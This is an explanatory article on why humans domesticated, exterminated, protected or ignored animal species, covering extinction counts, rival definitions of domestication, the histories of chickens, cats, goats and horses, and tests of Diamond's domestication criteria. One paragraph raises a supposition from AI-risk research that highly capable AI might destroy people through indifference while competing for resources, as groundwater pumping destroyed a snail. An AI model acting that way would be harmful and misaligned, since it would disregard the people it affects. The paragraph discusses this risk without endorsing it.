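# Why humans domesticated some species, exterminated others and ignored most

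## The possible outcomes and how to count them

Humans have bred a few dozen kinds of animal for food, work or company. They have tried to wipe out others as pests or carriers of disease, hunted some to extinction, and destroyed a larger number as a side effect of other activities. They have had no deliberate dealings with most of the Earth's millions of species, many of which they have not yet found.

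Zoologists, archaeologists and historians tend to study these outcomes one at a time, but the question of why a species met one fate and not another spans all their fields. Answering it requires a shared vocabulary and some idea of how reliable the counts are.

### How a species disappears

The textbook definition of a species is a group of organisms that breed with one another, have fertile young, and do not normally breed with outsiders. This works well enough for mammals and birds but not for bacteria, which reproduce by dividing. Taxonomists (the biologists who name and classify living things) mostly go by body form and, increasingly, by DNA. A population is the part of a species that lives in one area and breeds mainly within itself.

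Extirpation is the disappearance of a species from one region while it survives in another. The lion has gone from North Africa and Southwest Asia, according to IUCN NL's *First 1,000 fungi on IUCN Red List reveal growing threats*, but still lives further south in Africa. A species is extinct when its last member anywhere has died. The International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN), which keeps the Red List, the standard world register of extinction risk, requires "no reasonable doubt that the last individual has died", as quoted in Our World in Data's *Extinct (EX) species* (2026). Assessors presume a species extinct only after exhaustive searches throughout its historic range, at suitable times of day and year, have found nothing.

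A species can lose nearly all its populations without being counted as extinct. The review *Circling the drain* reports 338 recorded extinctions of vertebrate species since 1500. It argues that such totals make the damage look slow, because most of the losses so far have been of populations rather than whole species.

### Six outcomes

A population becomes domesticated when it evolves under human influence, though biologists disagree over whether people must also control its breeding. Sheep, for example, were domesticated from a wild Asian species. The geographer Jared Diamond counts 14 domesticated species among 148 large land mammals.

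Deliberate extermination means that people set out to remove every member of a species, from a region or from the world, and succeeded. For centuries rulers and landowners in Britain paid for dead wolves, and wild wolves were gone from there by the end of the eighteenth century.

People used other species until none were left. Steller's sea cow, a huge relative of the manatee, fed Russian fur hunters in the Bering Sea for 27 years after the naturalist Georg Steller first saw it in 1741. Nobody reported a live one after 1768.

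Incidental destruction is a separate outcome, because the people responsible were after something else. Parreys' thermal snail lived only in Lake Pețea, a warm spring-fed lake in Romania. Heavy groundwater pumping dried out almost the whole lake in 2014, and the last captive snail died in June 2016 (Fräßdorf 2026, *2026: IUCN lists 15 more animal species as extinct*).

People have left most species alone. Examples include the snails and limpets of hydrothermal vents (hot springs on the deep ocean floor), many of which biologists discovered only within the past ten years.

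Finally, people have deliberately protected some species. The numbat, a small Australian marsupial, was down to about 300 animals by the end of the 1970s, after introduced foxes and feral cats spread through its range. Conservationists killed the predators, set up predator-proof reserves and released zoo-bred animals. Fräßdorf puts the current population at 2,000 to 3,000, on about 0.04% of the original range.

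### What people wanted and what happened

These labels combine what people wanted for a species with what became of it, and the two are better treated separately. "Exterminated" describes both, while "left alone" describes what people wanted and only suggests what became of the species.

What people want for a species often differs from what happens to it. City authorities have poisoned and trapped brown rats for generations, yet the brown rat is one of the most successful mammals alive. The sea cow hunters had every reason to want sea cows to last, but the animals died out. The keepers of the last thermal snails tried to breed them and failed. On Christmas Island, an Australian territory in the Indian Ocean, a flea and a tick that lived only on Maclear's rat have not been found since the rat died out around 1902. Probably no one had wanted the flea either to survive or to disappear. *This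 is the way the world ends* (Woinarski, Braby and colleagues, 2024) cites the case as a double loss.

The last attitude, indifference, is having no aim for or against the other party. Hostility is an aim against it, as when a wolf hunter wants fewer wolves and goes out of his way to reduce their number. Interest in a species as a resource is also an aim about the species, though a selfish one. A shepherd wants live sheep, and a sea cow hunter wants sea cows within reach, at least until he has enough meat. People with either attitude pay attention to the animal. An indifferent party gives the animal no weight in its decisions, but may still exterminate the species.

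People can be indifferent to an animal they know about, and they are always indifferent to one they have never heard of, because they can have no aims for it. Indifference is also an attitude of particular people at particular times. At Lake Pețea, some people wanted water and others wanted the snail to live. Those who wanted water prevailed, and the others' concern did not help the snail. Strictly speaking, it would still be wrong to say that humanity was indifferent to it.

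Researchers who study the risks of advanced AI, meaning AI systems more capable than people at most tasks that matter for gaining and using power, have reason to look at this history because humans are the only known species to have become far more capable than all the others. Many of the losses that followed involved no ill will. These researchers worry that such AI systems could come to treat people roughly as the pump operators treated the snail, because they would have different projects and need the same resources. The comparison is clearly weaker in one respect, since people are designing AI systems, whereas snails played no part in designing humans.

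### One species, several outcomes

A single species can have several outcomes, because each outcome applies to a particular population, place and period. Hunters had wiped out the Arabian oryx, a desert antelope, in the wild by the 1970s, but zoos and breeding centres kept the species going. *Sei whale rebounds, once-extinct-in-the-wild Arabian oryx edges towards recovery* (Nitnaware, December 2026) reports that more than 1,200 mature animals now live in the wild. The oryx was therefore both used up in the wild and later protected. The sei whale has a similar history. Whalers cut it to around 15,000 mature animals by the mid-1970s, and protection has let it recover to around 45,000, which may still be 50 to 70% below its 1956 level.

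In Australia, the cat is a pet, an accidental exterminator of other species and the target of a killing campaign. People domesticated it and carried it there, where it went wild and became one of the main killers of small native mammals. Conservationists now shoot or poison feral cats to protect numbats.

Causes can also overlap. The slender-billed curlew, a migratory bird last seen for certain in Morocco in 1995, lost its wetlands to drainage while hunters shot it. Fräßdorf (2025), in *IUCN Red List 2025*, names both causes, and no one can say how much of the decline each caused. Any tally by outcome therefore involves judgment about which cause came first or contributed most.

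### The orders of magnitude

To describe a species formally, a taxonomist must publish an account of it and designate a type specimen, the reference example for the name. *Substantial Neotropical bat diversity likely remains undescribed and vulnerable to extinction* puts the number of named species at about 1.9 million, while *Croaking for haste*, a study of frog descriptions, puts it at more than 2.3 million. The counts differ partly because different biologists have sometimes named the same species.

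The usual reference for species that nobody has named is *How Many Species Are There on Earth and in the Ocean?* by Mora, Tittensor and colleagues (2011). It estimates that there are about 8.7 million species of eukaryotes (animals, plants, fungi and other organisms whose cells have a nucleus), give or take 1.3 million. The estimate relies on a regularity in how biologists group species into genera, genera into families, and so on up to phyla. Biologists now rarely discover new phyla and classes, so the curve of discoveries over time is flattening, and one can estimate the total at which it will level off. The researchers estimated this total for each level from phylum down to genus, fitted a line through the results, and extended it one level further, to species.

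Wiens (2023), in *How many species are there on Earth?*, credits the method but doubts that the total is final. DNA work suggests that for each insect species identified by appearance, there may be about three more that look the same, which would bring insects alone to around 20 million. Wiens also gives reasons why that could be too high, including that undescribed insects may have smaller ranges and so fewer look-alikes. Bacteria are the most uncertain group, with estimates from the low millions to the low trillions.

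| Quantity | Figure | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Species with a scientific name | about 1.9 to 2.3 million | *Substantial Neotropical bat diversity*; *Croaking for haste* |
| Living species, excluding bacteria and archaea | about 8.7 million | Mora and colleagues |
| Living species, full range of published estimates | 2 million to 3 trillion | Wiens |
| Species whose extinction risk IUCN has assessed | 175,909 (July 2026) | Fräßdorf |
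| Species on the Red List as extinct | 935 (October 2025) | Fräßdorf |
| Large land mammals domesticated | 14 of 148 | Diamond |

The share of species that have gone extinct depends a good deal on the denominator. Stolte (2025) reported in *Extinction rates have slowed across many plant and animal groups, study shows* that Kristen Saban and John Wiens worked from 912 extinctions among almost 2 million species, or about one in 2,000. Dividing the 935 extinctions on the Red List by the number of species IUCN has assessed gives about one in 185. Neither is the true rate, because the first counts every unexamined species as a survivor and the second comes from a sample that biologists did not choose at random.

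### What distorts the counts

The largest distortion in the counts comes from the uneven attention researchers give to different species. May (2011), in *Why Worry about How Many Species and Their Loss?*, noted that taxonomists divide their effort about equally among vertebrates, plants and invertebrates, although invertebrate species outnumber vertebrates by roughly a hundred to one. May attributes this to narcissism, because people study animals that resemble them. The Red List is also skewed toward vertebrates, which make up 38% of the species assessed, compared with 17% for invertebrates, according to Akçakaya, Milner-Gulland and colleagues (2026) in *Three decades of classifying threatened species*. Tanalgo (2025), in *Gaps in trait data and conservation impediments from the Raunkiæran shortfall*, found that among land vertebrates in the Philippines, larger and more widespread species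 have more complete records of traits such as diet, litter size and lifespan, while threatened species have less complete ones. The data are therefore weakest where they are most needed to identify the traits that doomed a species.

Some species also vanish before anyone names them. For frogs, an average of 11.3 years passes between the collection of the first specimen and the published description, according to *Croaking for haste*. Taxonomists described the little bettong, an Australian marsupial, in 2025 from bones and mummified remains, and the IUCN listed it as extinct a year later.

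Woinarski and colleagues estimated how many Australian invertebrate species have died out since Europeans settled the continent in 1788. They started with published estimates of how many land and freshwater invertebrate species live only in Australia, which range from about 172,000 to 1.8 million. They multiplied these by the proportion that has died out, taken in one version from well-studied Australian plants and vertebrates (1.07% on average) and in another from invertebrates that IUCN has assessed worldwide. Thousands of random draws from those ranges gave a central estimate of 9,111 extinctions, with plausible bounds of 1,465 and 56,828, compared with ten in the official record.

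The calculation assumes that insects and worms die out at roughly the same rate as frogs and flowering plants, and the evidence for that is mixed. None of Australia's 218 endemic butterflies is known to have died out, but butterflies can fly, and many other invertebrates live only in a single gully or on a single host. On Christmas Island, 49 of 200 endemic invertebrates have gone unreported for at least a century. By contrast, *Recent extinctions of plant and animal genera are rare, localized, and decelerated* (Wiens and Saban, 2025) reports that most of the 102 genera it counts as lost in the past 500 years were mammals or birds, and that losses were rare even among the thousands of arthropod genera that assessors have examined. Some of that rarity must reflect how hard it is to prove that a beetle is extinct. Even so, the low end of the Australian estimate is more than a hundred times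 the official tally, and only a very large error could close that gap.

Dates also complicate the count. Counts usually start in 1500, which suits written records but leaves out most of the human past. *The past and future human impact on mammalian diversity* counts at least 351 mammal species that have died out in the last 126,000 years, only 80 of them since 1500. Listings also lag far behind extinctions. One of the 15 animals that IUCN added to the extinct list in July 2026 was a moth that a collector had caught once, in the Azores in 1903. Taxonomic revision can add extinctions without any new deaths, when biologists decide that museum skins filed under a living species belong to a separate, extinct one. Species can also come off the list. The July 2026 update removed a Californian fly after someone found it alive in 2023.

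For these reasons, the total is a slow and partial measure. In 2019 the Red List had 873 extinctions among 105,732 assessed species (World Economic Forum, *Over a quarter of species measured are at risk of extinction*, 2019). By October 2025 the number of assessed species had risen by 63% and the number of extinctions by 7%.

Our World in Data's *Number of described species* (2026) notes that the standard count of mammals omits sheep, goats and dromedaries, so the animals that people changed most are missing from the total one might compare them with.

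Some outcomes are not yet final. The emperor penguin breeds farther from people than almost any other bird, but IUCN moved it to Endangered in April 2026 because changes in sea ice are likely to halve its numbers by the 2080s, according to IUCN's *Emperor penguin and Antarctic fur seal now Endangered due to climate change* (2026). Of the 201 assessed mollusc species that live only at vents, 125 are at risk, chiefly because companies want to mine the seabed around them. More than 30 others are in no danger for now because all their known populations happen to be inside marine reserves that ban mining.

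## What domestication is and how it began

Biologists agree that sheep are domesticated but disagree about what makes a species domesticated. In *Seeking consensus on the domestication concept*, Spengler, Tang and colleagues (2025) compared about fifty published definitions on nine points, including whether domestication must involve heritable change, whether people must benefit and whether they must control the other species. They concluded that scholars have never agreed even on which organisms count as domesticated.

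Most scholars separate domestication from taming. Taming accustoms a single wild-born animal to people but changes nothing that it can pass on, so a trainer has to start again with its young. Working elephants are the standard example. People in Asia have used them for hauling and war for several thousand years, mostly by catching wild elephants and training them. The distinction was once less sharp. In 1984 the animal behaviour researcher Edward Price counted the adjustments an animal makes in its own lifetime as part of domestication. *Welfare of American mink, red and Arctic foxes, raccoon dog and chinchilla*, a 2025 scientific opinion on fur farming, leaves these out because every captive animal makes them.

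### Three definitions and six animals

Jared Diamond defines a domesticated animal as one that people have bred in captivity and changed from its wild ancestors, making it more useful to the people who control its breeding and food supply. The emphasis on breeding dates from the nineteenth century. According to *The concepts of "domestication" and "artificial selection"*, a 2026 paper on Darwin's use of the terms, reproduction under human control became the test of domestication in the acclimatisation societies of the time, which tried to establish useful species in new countries.

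Other scholars define domestication as a relationship that benefits both species. In *Core questions in domestication research* (2015), Melinda Zeder, an archaeologist at the Smithsonian Institution, called it a coevolutionary mutualism, meaning that the two species help each other survive and breed, and each evolves in response to the other. In *What is domestication?* (2022), Purugganan adds that one species must control the other's fitness, its success in leaving offspring, to get goods or services from it. This definition covers ants that grow fungus as well as human farmers.

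Lord, Larson and colleagues (2025), in *A universally applicable definition for domestication*, define domestication as evolution in response to a human-made niche, an environment that human activity creates or maintains, such as a field, a barn or a city. Their definition leaves out both control and benefit. A population is domestic once it can no longer sustain itself outside that niche. Such populations are at the far end of the paper's five-step scale of tolerance for human disturbance.

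The three definitions sort six familiar animals quite differently.

| Animal | Control of breeding, for use | Mutual benefit | Dependence on a human-made niche |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horse | yes | yes | no |
| Working elephant | no | doubtful | no |
| House cat | partly | probably | yes in Eurasia, no in Australia |
| House sparrow | no | no | yes |
| Bed bug | no | no | probably |
| Farmed fox | yes | doubtful | no |

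Diamond's definition fits modern farming. It includes the horse and the farmed fox, whose mates people choose, and leaves out the working elephant. But people often have little control over animals that nobody would call wild. Lord and colleagues estimate that 76 to 83% of the world's dogs live outside direct human control. Most house cats choose their own mates, and donkey owners in Africa do little to manage their animals' breeding, as Lecocq and Toomey (2021) note in *A workflow to design new directed domestication programs*. The definition is also a poor guide to how domestication began, since control and usefulness may both have come late.

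Under the mutual-benefit definition, it doesn't matter who picks the cat's mates, because cats get food and shelter and people get fewer mice. Taken literally, though, the definition requires showing that both populations leave more offspring than they otherwise would, counting every effect. Lord and colleagues doubt that anyone can do this for humans. Farming gave people more starch, but also worse teeth and vitamin shortages, and measles probably descends from a cattle virus. Reciprocal evolution is no easier to establish. Some human populations have evolved to digest milk in adulthood, perhaps in response to cattle and camels. Researchers have also attributed the extra copies of a starch-digesting gene that some people carry to farming, but other work dates selection for those copies to hundreds of thousands of years before farming began. Fur farmers have greatly increased the number of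 foxes but kill most of them young, so whether foxes benefit depends on whether one counts their descendants or considers the lives they lead.

A field biologist can observe whether a population depends on a human-made niche without guessing at ancient motives. In one study, cameras ran for 4,000 nights in a Mediterranean forest with scattered farms, and photographed cats only at farms still in use. Lord and colleagues accept that their definition has results many people would find odd. House sparrows count as domestic, and bed bugs probably do, but horses do not because feral herds survive without human help. Farmed foxes do not count either, because escapees do well in the wild. In the paper's supplement, *Evolving around humans*, they explain that a captive group takes the status of the self-sustaining population it came from. Poodles are therefore domestic because dogs are, and working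 elephants are wild because they come from wild populations.

The main objection to this definition is that a population could become domestic without evolving. Kohl (2025), in *Domestication is adaptive evolution in response to human use*, points out that birds that nest in tree holes would qualify if loggers felled the old forest and left them only nest boxes. Robert Spengler makes a similar point about cats in Spengler and Oliveira (2026), *Response to: Towards a universal definition of 'domestication'*. As a boy in upstate New York, he often saw cats deep in the woods, but coyotes have since recovered and feral cats are now rarely seen there. Under the new definition, protecting coyotes helped to domesticate the cats. Lord and colleagues had already accepted such a result, writing that honey bees would become domestic if people destroyed their natural nest sites and they could find no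 others. The dispute is over whether "domestic" should describe something inherited in the animal or its relation to its surroundings.

Kohl proposes an intermediate definition, under which a population is undergoing domestication if it provides people with a service or resource and evolves to provide more of it, whether or not anyone intends the change. This definition includes the horse and the farmed fox and does not require people to control breeding. It is the most useful definition for asking why people ended up with livestock and pets, because it excludes species such as the sparrow and the bed bug, which have done well around people without serving them and for different reasons.

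### Animals that came to people: chickens and cats

Whichever definition they prefer, most researchers now describe how domestication began using the three pathways Zeder set out in *Pathways to Animal Domestication* (2012): commensal, prey and directed. In a commensal relationship, one species benefits from living beside another, which is neither helped nor harmed.

The commensal pathway begins when wild animals come to feed where people clear ground, store grain and throw away scraps. Animals that tolerate people nearby get more of the food and leave more young, so the population around the settlement gradually becomes calmer. *The Evolution of Animal Domestication* (Larson and Fuller, 2014) describes the later stages as habituation, then partnership, and finally captivity and controlled breeding. Dogs, the first domestic animals, took this route while people still lived by hunting and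 gathering.

The chicken descends from the red junglefowl, a forest bird of South and Southeast Asia. Larson and Fuller report that 8,000-year-old bones from northern China, once thought to be from domestic chickens, were later identified as pheasant. The oldest bones now widely accepted as domestic chicken come from Ban Non Wat in central Thailand and date from about 1650 to 1250 BCE. Farmers in the region had begun to grow rice in unflooded fields, which attracted the junglefowl, according to Lord and colleagues. More than 500 years passed before people made chickens part of their diet. Chickens reached Europe around 800 BCE, and people there buried some of the earliest ones without butchering them. Food therefore cannot explain why chickens first lived among people, although nearly all chickens today are raised for it.

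Cats followed mice into human settlements. When people in the Near East first settled in permanent villages, house mice displaced a wild relative there, but the house mice lost ground again when people went back to moving around. Grain stores later fed large numbers of mice, and wildcats came to hunt them. By about 11,000 years ago, people had taken cats by boat to Cyprus. Larson and Fuller treated these cats, along with others from an early village in China, as evidence that cats were domesticated in two places.

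Later work has shown that the Chinese animals were leopard cats, a separate species. They lived around villages for some 3,500 years without becoming domestic and then disappeared from them, so living off human settlements is evidently not enough to make a species domestic, even over thousands of years. Geneticists studying ancient remains reported in 2025 that Europe's domestic cats came from North Africa only about 2,000 years ago, not with the first farmers from the Near East. The cats on Cyprus may have been tame or tolerated wildcats that left few descendants among modern pets.

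### From hunting to herding: goats

Large grazing animals avoided the people who hunted them, so the prey pathway begins with human action, though not with a plan to domesticate anything. In Larson and Fuller's account, settled hunters killed too many of the animals nearby and began to spare some to keep up the supply. They went on to control the herd's movements, and later its feeding and breeding. At each stage the animals that panicked or attacked were the hardest to keep, so people selected for docility without necessarily meaning to.

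Archaeologists can trace this change in animal bones. Hunters who want the most meat from each kill tend to take large adults. Herders kill most males young, because a few are enough to father the next generation, and keep the females for years. Limb bones finish growing at known ages and male goats are larger than females, so archaeologists can use the bones to tell whether a village hunted or herded its animals. By about 10,000 years ago, people in the Fertile Crescent, the arc of land from the Levant to western Iran, were killing young males and sparing females in several species.

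Goat bones from Ganj Dareh, a village in Iran's Zagros mountains dating from about 8200 BCE, fit the herders' pattern. Their DNA places most of the animals close to the ancestors of modern goats, yet they still had the size and horns of wild ones. Around the same period, people shipped goats, sheep and cattle to Cyprus before the animals' skeletons showed any detectable change. The animals' bodies changed over many generations after people began managing them.

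Some direct evidence supports the idea that shortage led to domestication. At Sha'ar Hagolan in Israel, hunters had severely depleted the local wild cattle and pigs before those species became domestic there. But neither scarcity nor careful hunting was enough. Hunters in the same region tried to spare breeding female gazelles, but gazelles never became domestic. In Libya, people penned and herded wild Barbary sheep, but gave them up once domestic sheep and goats arrived from the Near East about 8,000 years ago.

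Larson and Fuller argue that interbreeding explains most genetic signs of repeated domestication in livestock, including the modern goat DNA that at first seemed to show people had domesticated goats several times. When herders brought animals into a new region, the animals mated with local wild relatives and picked up their DNA. Farmers brought pigs to Europe from the Near East, for example, and the pigs bred with European wild boar until they had lost almost all of their Near Eastern ancestry. Pigs are also the clearest case of a species that was domesticated twice, in Anatolia and in East Asia.

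### Capture with a purpose: horses

The directed pathway is the only one that starts with the aim of domesticating a species. It became possible once people kept domestic animals and could imagine domesticating another species. They caught wild animals, bred them in captivity, and kept those that tolerated handling. Larson and Fuller place horses, donkeys and camels on this pathway because people wanted them largely for transport.

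For years the horses of the Botai, a people who lived in northern Kazakhstan around 3500 BCE, were the best candidates for the first domestic horses. Archaeologists found traces of mare's milk in Botai pots and wear on horse teeth that they attributed to bridles, though others think the Botai only hunted horses. Ancient DNA then showed that Botai horses belonged to the line that led to Przewalski's horse, the stocky wild horse of Mongolia, and were not the main ancestors of modern domestic horses.

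Modern horses come from the steppe around the lower Volga and Don rivers, in what is now Russia. In 2025 geneticists used a long series of ancient genomes to trace which traits breeders had favoured and when. A variant of a gene that affects behaviour in mice spread about 5,000 years ago, which suggests that people selected for temperament first. From about 4,750 years ago they strongly favoured variants of another gene, linked to body shape in horses and to coordination and strength in mice. Signs of close inbreeding and shorter generations suggest that people were tightly controlling breeding by about 4,200 years ago. These horses then replaced nearly all others across Eurasia within a few centuries.

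If the Botai did keep horses, people domesticated the horse at least twice, and the first domesticated horses contributed very little to the ancestry of those alive today. The successful line fits Diamond's definition unusually well, because breeders controlled its reproduction and changed it in ways that made it more useful.

### How far it was a decision

The Victorian scientist Francis Galton thought that dogs came from wolf pups that people caught and raised. Hunter-gatherers in many places do keep wild pets, but his theory explains tame wolves better than it explains dogs, whose tolerance of people is inherited. It also treats domestication as a choice people made.

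A fox experiment begun in the Soviet Union in the 1950s suggested another explanation. The geneticist Dmitry Belyaev tested how farmed silver foxes reacted to a hand in their cage and bred only the least aggressive. Larson and Fuller report that over forty years the foxes developed piebald coats, drooping ears and shorter snouts, although Belyaev had never selected for these traits. If the look of domestic animals is a by-product of tameness, it could have appeared in early herds without anyone intending it. Larson later became more doubtful, and in *Brain Size Does Not Rescue Domestication Syndrome*, Lord, Larson and Karlsson argue that there is too little evidence that the same traits accompany domestication in all animals. Belyaev's foxes also came from stock that fur farmers had already bred for decades.

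Selection for tameness may not need a breeder. In 2002, researchers put 12 wild house mice in an empty Swiss barn, gave them unlimited food and kept predators out. The mice could come and go. The researchers handled each mouse several times in its life but never chose which ones bred. *A longitudinal study of phenotypic changes in early domestication of house mice* (Geiger, Sánchez-Villagra and Lindholm, 2018) reports that the share of adults with white patches of fur rose from 2.5% in 2010 to 5.4% in 2016, and that pups' heads became shorter for their weight. The researchers suspect that mice that feared people left and bolder ones stayed. They did not test this directly, and they acknowledge that chance, diet or the lack of predators could explain some of the change.

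In *Tracking domestication signals across populations of North American raccoons*, Apostolov, Bradley and colleagues (2025) used photographs taken by the public and found shorter snouts in urban raccoons than in rural ones. They think this could be an early stage of the commensal pathway, even though no one is trying to domesticate raccoons.

The commensal pathway does not require a human. *Domestication via the commensal pathway in a fish-invertebrate mutualism* describes a fish that domesticated an invertebrate this way. The intentions needed for the other two pathways are known only in people. Goat herders made many decisions, but each one was probably about next year's supply of meat. The bones show which animals herders killed and when, but not whether anyone foresaw that goats would become tamer or smaller.

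Early herders seem to have controlled breeding only loosely. A breeder trying to improve a herd would keep wild males away from it, but goats, sheep, pigs, horses and donkeys went on interbreeding with their wild relatives long after people began keeping them, and reindeer still do. Washington University in St. Louis' *The story of animal domestication retold* summarises a review of large herbivores which found that deliberate breeding and isolation from wild animals mattered less than researchers had assumed.

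Some scholars would change the language to match. *Unravelling domestication*, the introduction to a 2025 collection of papers, endorses saying that mice evolved domestication traits rather than that ancient people domesticated mice. The wording affects how scholars judge past societies. Anthropologists have long puzzled over why some peoples, for example in the Amazon, domesticated no animals. Some answer that these peoples saw the world differently and did not want to. Spengler and colleagues object that the question assumes domestication was an intellectual achievement that a society could attempt and fail at. If the early stages were unplanned everywhere, a lack of livestock was not a failure.

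This argument is strongest for the earliest cases, because the first people to live with dogs or herd goats had no domestic animal to copy. It is weaker for the horse and does not apply to many recently domesticated species. The world's pet hamsters descend from one pair of siblings taken from the Syrian desert in 1930. Breeders began domesticating bumblebees in the 1980s because honey bees pollinate greenhouse tomatoes poorly. But Lecocq and Toomey report that many of the planned domestication programmes begun since 1900 ended within a couple of years because of technical problems, poor returns or the nature of the animal.

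## Why only a few species were domesticated

People have kept many more kinds of wild animals in pens or as pets than they have domesticated. Most wild animals may have been unsuitable for domestication, or people may have been able to domesticate them but had no good reason to persist.

### The lists of Darwin and Galton

According to Steklis, Peñaherrera-Aguirre and colleagues (2024), in *Why Were Zebras Not Domesticated?*, Darwin thought that a species could be domesticated only if it was social, so that its members would accept a person as head of the herd, and if it would breed under artificial conditions. He considered both traits less important than the species' usefulness to people.

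Darwin's cousin Francis Galton gave more weight to the animal's own traits. In *Domestication of Animals*, he observed that people everywhere keep pets, that many tribes have sacred animals, and that ancient kings imported great numbers of captive animals for show. He reasoned that every notable animal had had repeated chances to become domesticated, and concluded that people had long ago found all the species that met the necessary conditions.

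Galton listed six conditions for domestication. The animal should be hardy, have a natural liking for people, love comfort, be useful, breed freely and be easy to tend. Goats and hogs that sailors left on islands mostly thrived, which he took as a sign of hardiness. He thought an animal with no attachment to people would fret itself to death or escape. He admitted a few exceptions to his theory, including the African elephant and the North American reindeer.

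Taming a pet tests only part of what domestication requires, though Galton counted every pet as a trial of it. Raising a fawn tests whether one deer will tolerate people, but it shows little about whether deer will breed in a pen or whether anyone will keep feeding their descendants for twenty generations.

### Diamond's 148 candidates

Jared Diamond revived the argument in *Guns, Germs, and Steel* (1997) and restated it in a 2002 article in *Nature*. He counted 148 species of wild land mammals that eat plants or a mixed diet and weigh more than about 45 kilograms, because animals of that size could supply meat, milk and muscle power in quantity. People domesticated 14 of them. Sheep, goats, cattle, pigs and horses spread over most of the world. The other nine mattered mainly in particular regions: the two camels, the donkey, the llama and alpaca (which he counted as one), the reindeer, the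 water buffalo, the yak, and two Asian relatives of cattle called Bali cattle and mithan.

In Eurasia, with which Diamond grouped North Africa, people domesticated 13 of 72 candidate species. They domesticated none of the 51 candidates in Africa south of the Sahara, one of 24 in the Americas, and none in Australia, which had only one candidate.

Diamond argued that most species were never domesticated because of the animals' own traits rather than any failing of the people who lived near them, and he gave six lines of evidence. Peoples outside Eurasia quickly adopted Eurasian livestock once they could get it. Ancient people domesticated the most valuable species early, and all 14 large domestic mammals by about 2500 BCE. People in separate places independently domesticated some of the same species. Modern breeders, despite their knowledge of genetics, have added few important species to the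 list. Ancient people regularly harvested thousands of wild species and knew their value, but never domesticated them. For many species, Diamond thought he could identify the trait that prevented domestication.

Jared Diamond described six traits a species needs to be domesticated and argued that lacking any one of them rules it out. He called this the Anna Karenina principle, after the first line of Tolstoy's novel: "Happy families are all alike; every unhappy family is unhappy in its own way."

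Diet is the first obstacle, because an animal converts only about a tenth of its food into body weight. A 1,000-pound cow takes 10,000 pounds of fodder, while a 1,000-pound meat-eater would need 10,000 pounds of livestock raised on 100,000 pounds of fodder. Slow growth is the second obstacle. Elephants take about 15 years to reach full size, so people who want working elephants have usually found it cheaper to catch them. Some animals will not breed in captivity. Indian rulers kept large numbers of cheetahs for hunting but almost never got cubs from them, probably because cheetah courtship involves long chases over open ground.

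The remaining three concern behaviour. Grizzly bears and African buffalo are too dangerous, as are zebras, according to Diamond. Gazelles panic and may batter themselves to death against the fence of an enclosure. Last, the animals should live in herds that have a ranking order and tolerate other herds nearby. A herder can then take the top rank and keep many animals together, which would be impossible with solitary, territorial animals.

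### The charge of circularity

Critics can object that the argument is circular. If the only evidence that a species was unsuitable is that nobody domesticated it, its unsuitability cannot explain why nobody did. Diamond's defence rests on his lines of evidence, which vary in strength but mostly do not depend on judging whether any particular species was suitable.

The argument from repeated domestication has weakened since 2002. Larson and Fuller attribute most of the genetic evidence for it to interbreeding with wild relatives, which leaves the pig as the clearest case. The quick spread of Eurasian livestock shows that Africans and Native Americans were capable herders, which was Diamond's main point against racial explanations. It doesn't show that their native animals were unsuitable, because people who can get domestic sheep have much less reason to domesticate a wild species. Herders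 in Libya who penned wild Barbary sheep gave them up for domestic sheep. Early success with the best species and slow progress afterwards would also fit both explanations, that the remaining animals were unsuitable or that people had less reason to domesticate them.

The charge of circularity is most serious for the specific obstacles Diamond named. He acknowledged that pigs, cattle, horses and camels sometimes kill people, so a bad temper must rule out a species only above some level. He did not set that level before looking at which species people had domesticated. Measuring a trait in many wild and domestic species, then testing whether it predicts which ones people domesticated, would avoid this problem.

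### Two statistical tests

Steklis and colleagues say they were the first to try this, using 65 species of hoofed mammal. They took body mass, breadth of diet and gregariousness from existing databases. To measure how badly a species reacts to people, they used capture myopathy, a condition in which an animal's muscles and heart are severely damaged after people chase, catch or handle it. Related species resemble one another through common descent and are not independent cases, so the researchers used a regression that accounts for the family tree.

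| Trait | Expected effect on domestication score | Estimated effect | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Susceptibility to capture myopathy | lower | −0.278 | 0.042 |
| Breadth of diet | higher | −0.224 | 0.064 |
| Gregariousness | higher | +0.304 | 0.073 |
| Body mass | higher | +0.060 | 0.654 |

The p-value is the chance of finding an association at least this strong if the trait made no difference, and researchers conventionally look for a value below 0.05. Only capture myopathy met that threshold. Steklis and colleagues conclude that the other traits did not matter, at least in hoofed mammals. That is a fair reading for body mass, but gregariousness missed the threshold so narrowly that the data can hardly distinguish its effect from that of capture myopathy. Diet breadth also came close, but in the opposite direction from the prediction, with fussier eaters scoring higher. The model accounted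 for about 21% of the variation between species, so most of the variation came from factors outside it.

The domestication score is a bigger problem, because it ranks horses, donkeys and camels above sheep, goats and cattle, though sheep and goats were among the first livestock. Wild species scored 0, species on the commensal or prey pathway scored 1, and species on the directed pathway, where people set out to domesticate the animal, scored 2. Species on more than one pathway got an average. The reasoning was that the directed pathway has fewer stages, so a species that took it must have been easier to domesticate.

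The researchers compared each domesticated species' score with the date when people first had close dealings with it, and found that species with more recent dates tended to score higher (a correlation of −0.58 between score and time elapsed). They read this as a sign that high-scoring species took less time to domesticate. But people could take the directed route only after learning from earlier livestock, so species on that route had to come later whatever their nature. The scale therefore partly measures how experienced the herders were. Steklis and colleagues concede that it does not separate the history of human skill from the animal's traits. A yes-or-no outcome would have been cruder but easier to interpret.

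Herds may also have lost their susceptibility to capture myopathy only after people had handled them for thousands of years. To show that wild horses lacked it too, Steklis and colleagues cite Przewalski's horses, among which vets in Mongolia and Hungary recorded very few deaths from exhaustion or heart trouble. This evidence is imperfect because all living Przewalski's horses descend from zoo animals, and their more distant ancestors include the horses that the Botai may have kept.

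Milla, Bastida and colleagues (2018), in *Phylogenetic patterns and phenotypic profiles of the species of plants and mammals*, listed the mammals farmed for food. The list has only 27 of some 5,400 species, even though it includes animals that farmers have only begun to breed, such as the moose, the musk ox and the African giant rat. The 27 species come from ten families, and about 40% of them belong to the cattle family. Crops are much more scattered, with 944 species in 120 plant families. The clustering among mammals suggests that some inherited traits make an animal suitable for farming. But for mammals, as for plants, a model that ignored the family tree fitted the data better than one in which relatedness strongly shaped the outcome.

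The researchers then compared 23 of the farmed mammals with wild ones. The farmed species were larger, had larger newborns and burned energy more slowly for their size, all signs of a fairly slow pace of life with few offspring. Many livestock species shrank after domestication, so the farmed species were probably larger to begin with.

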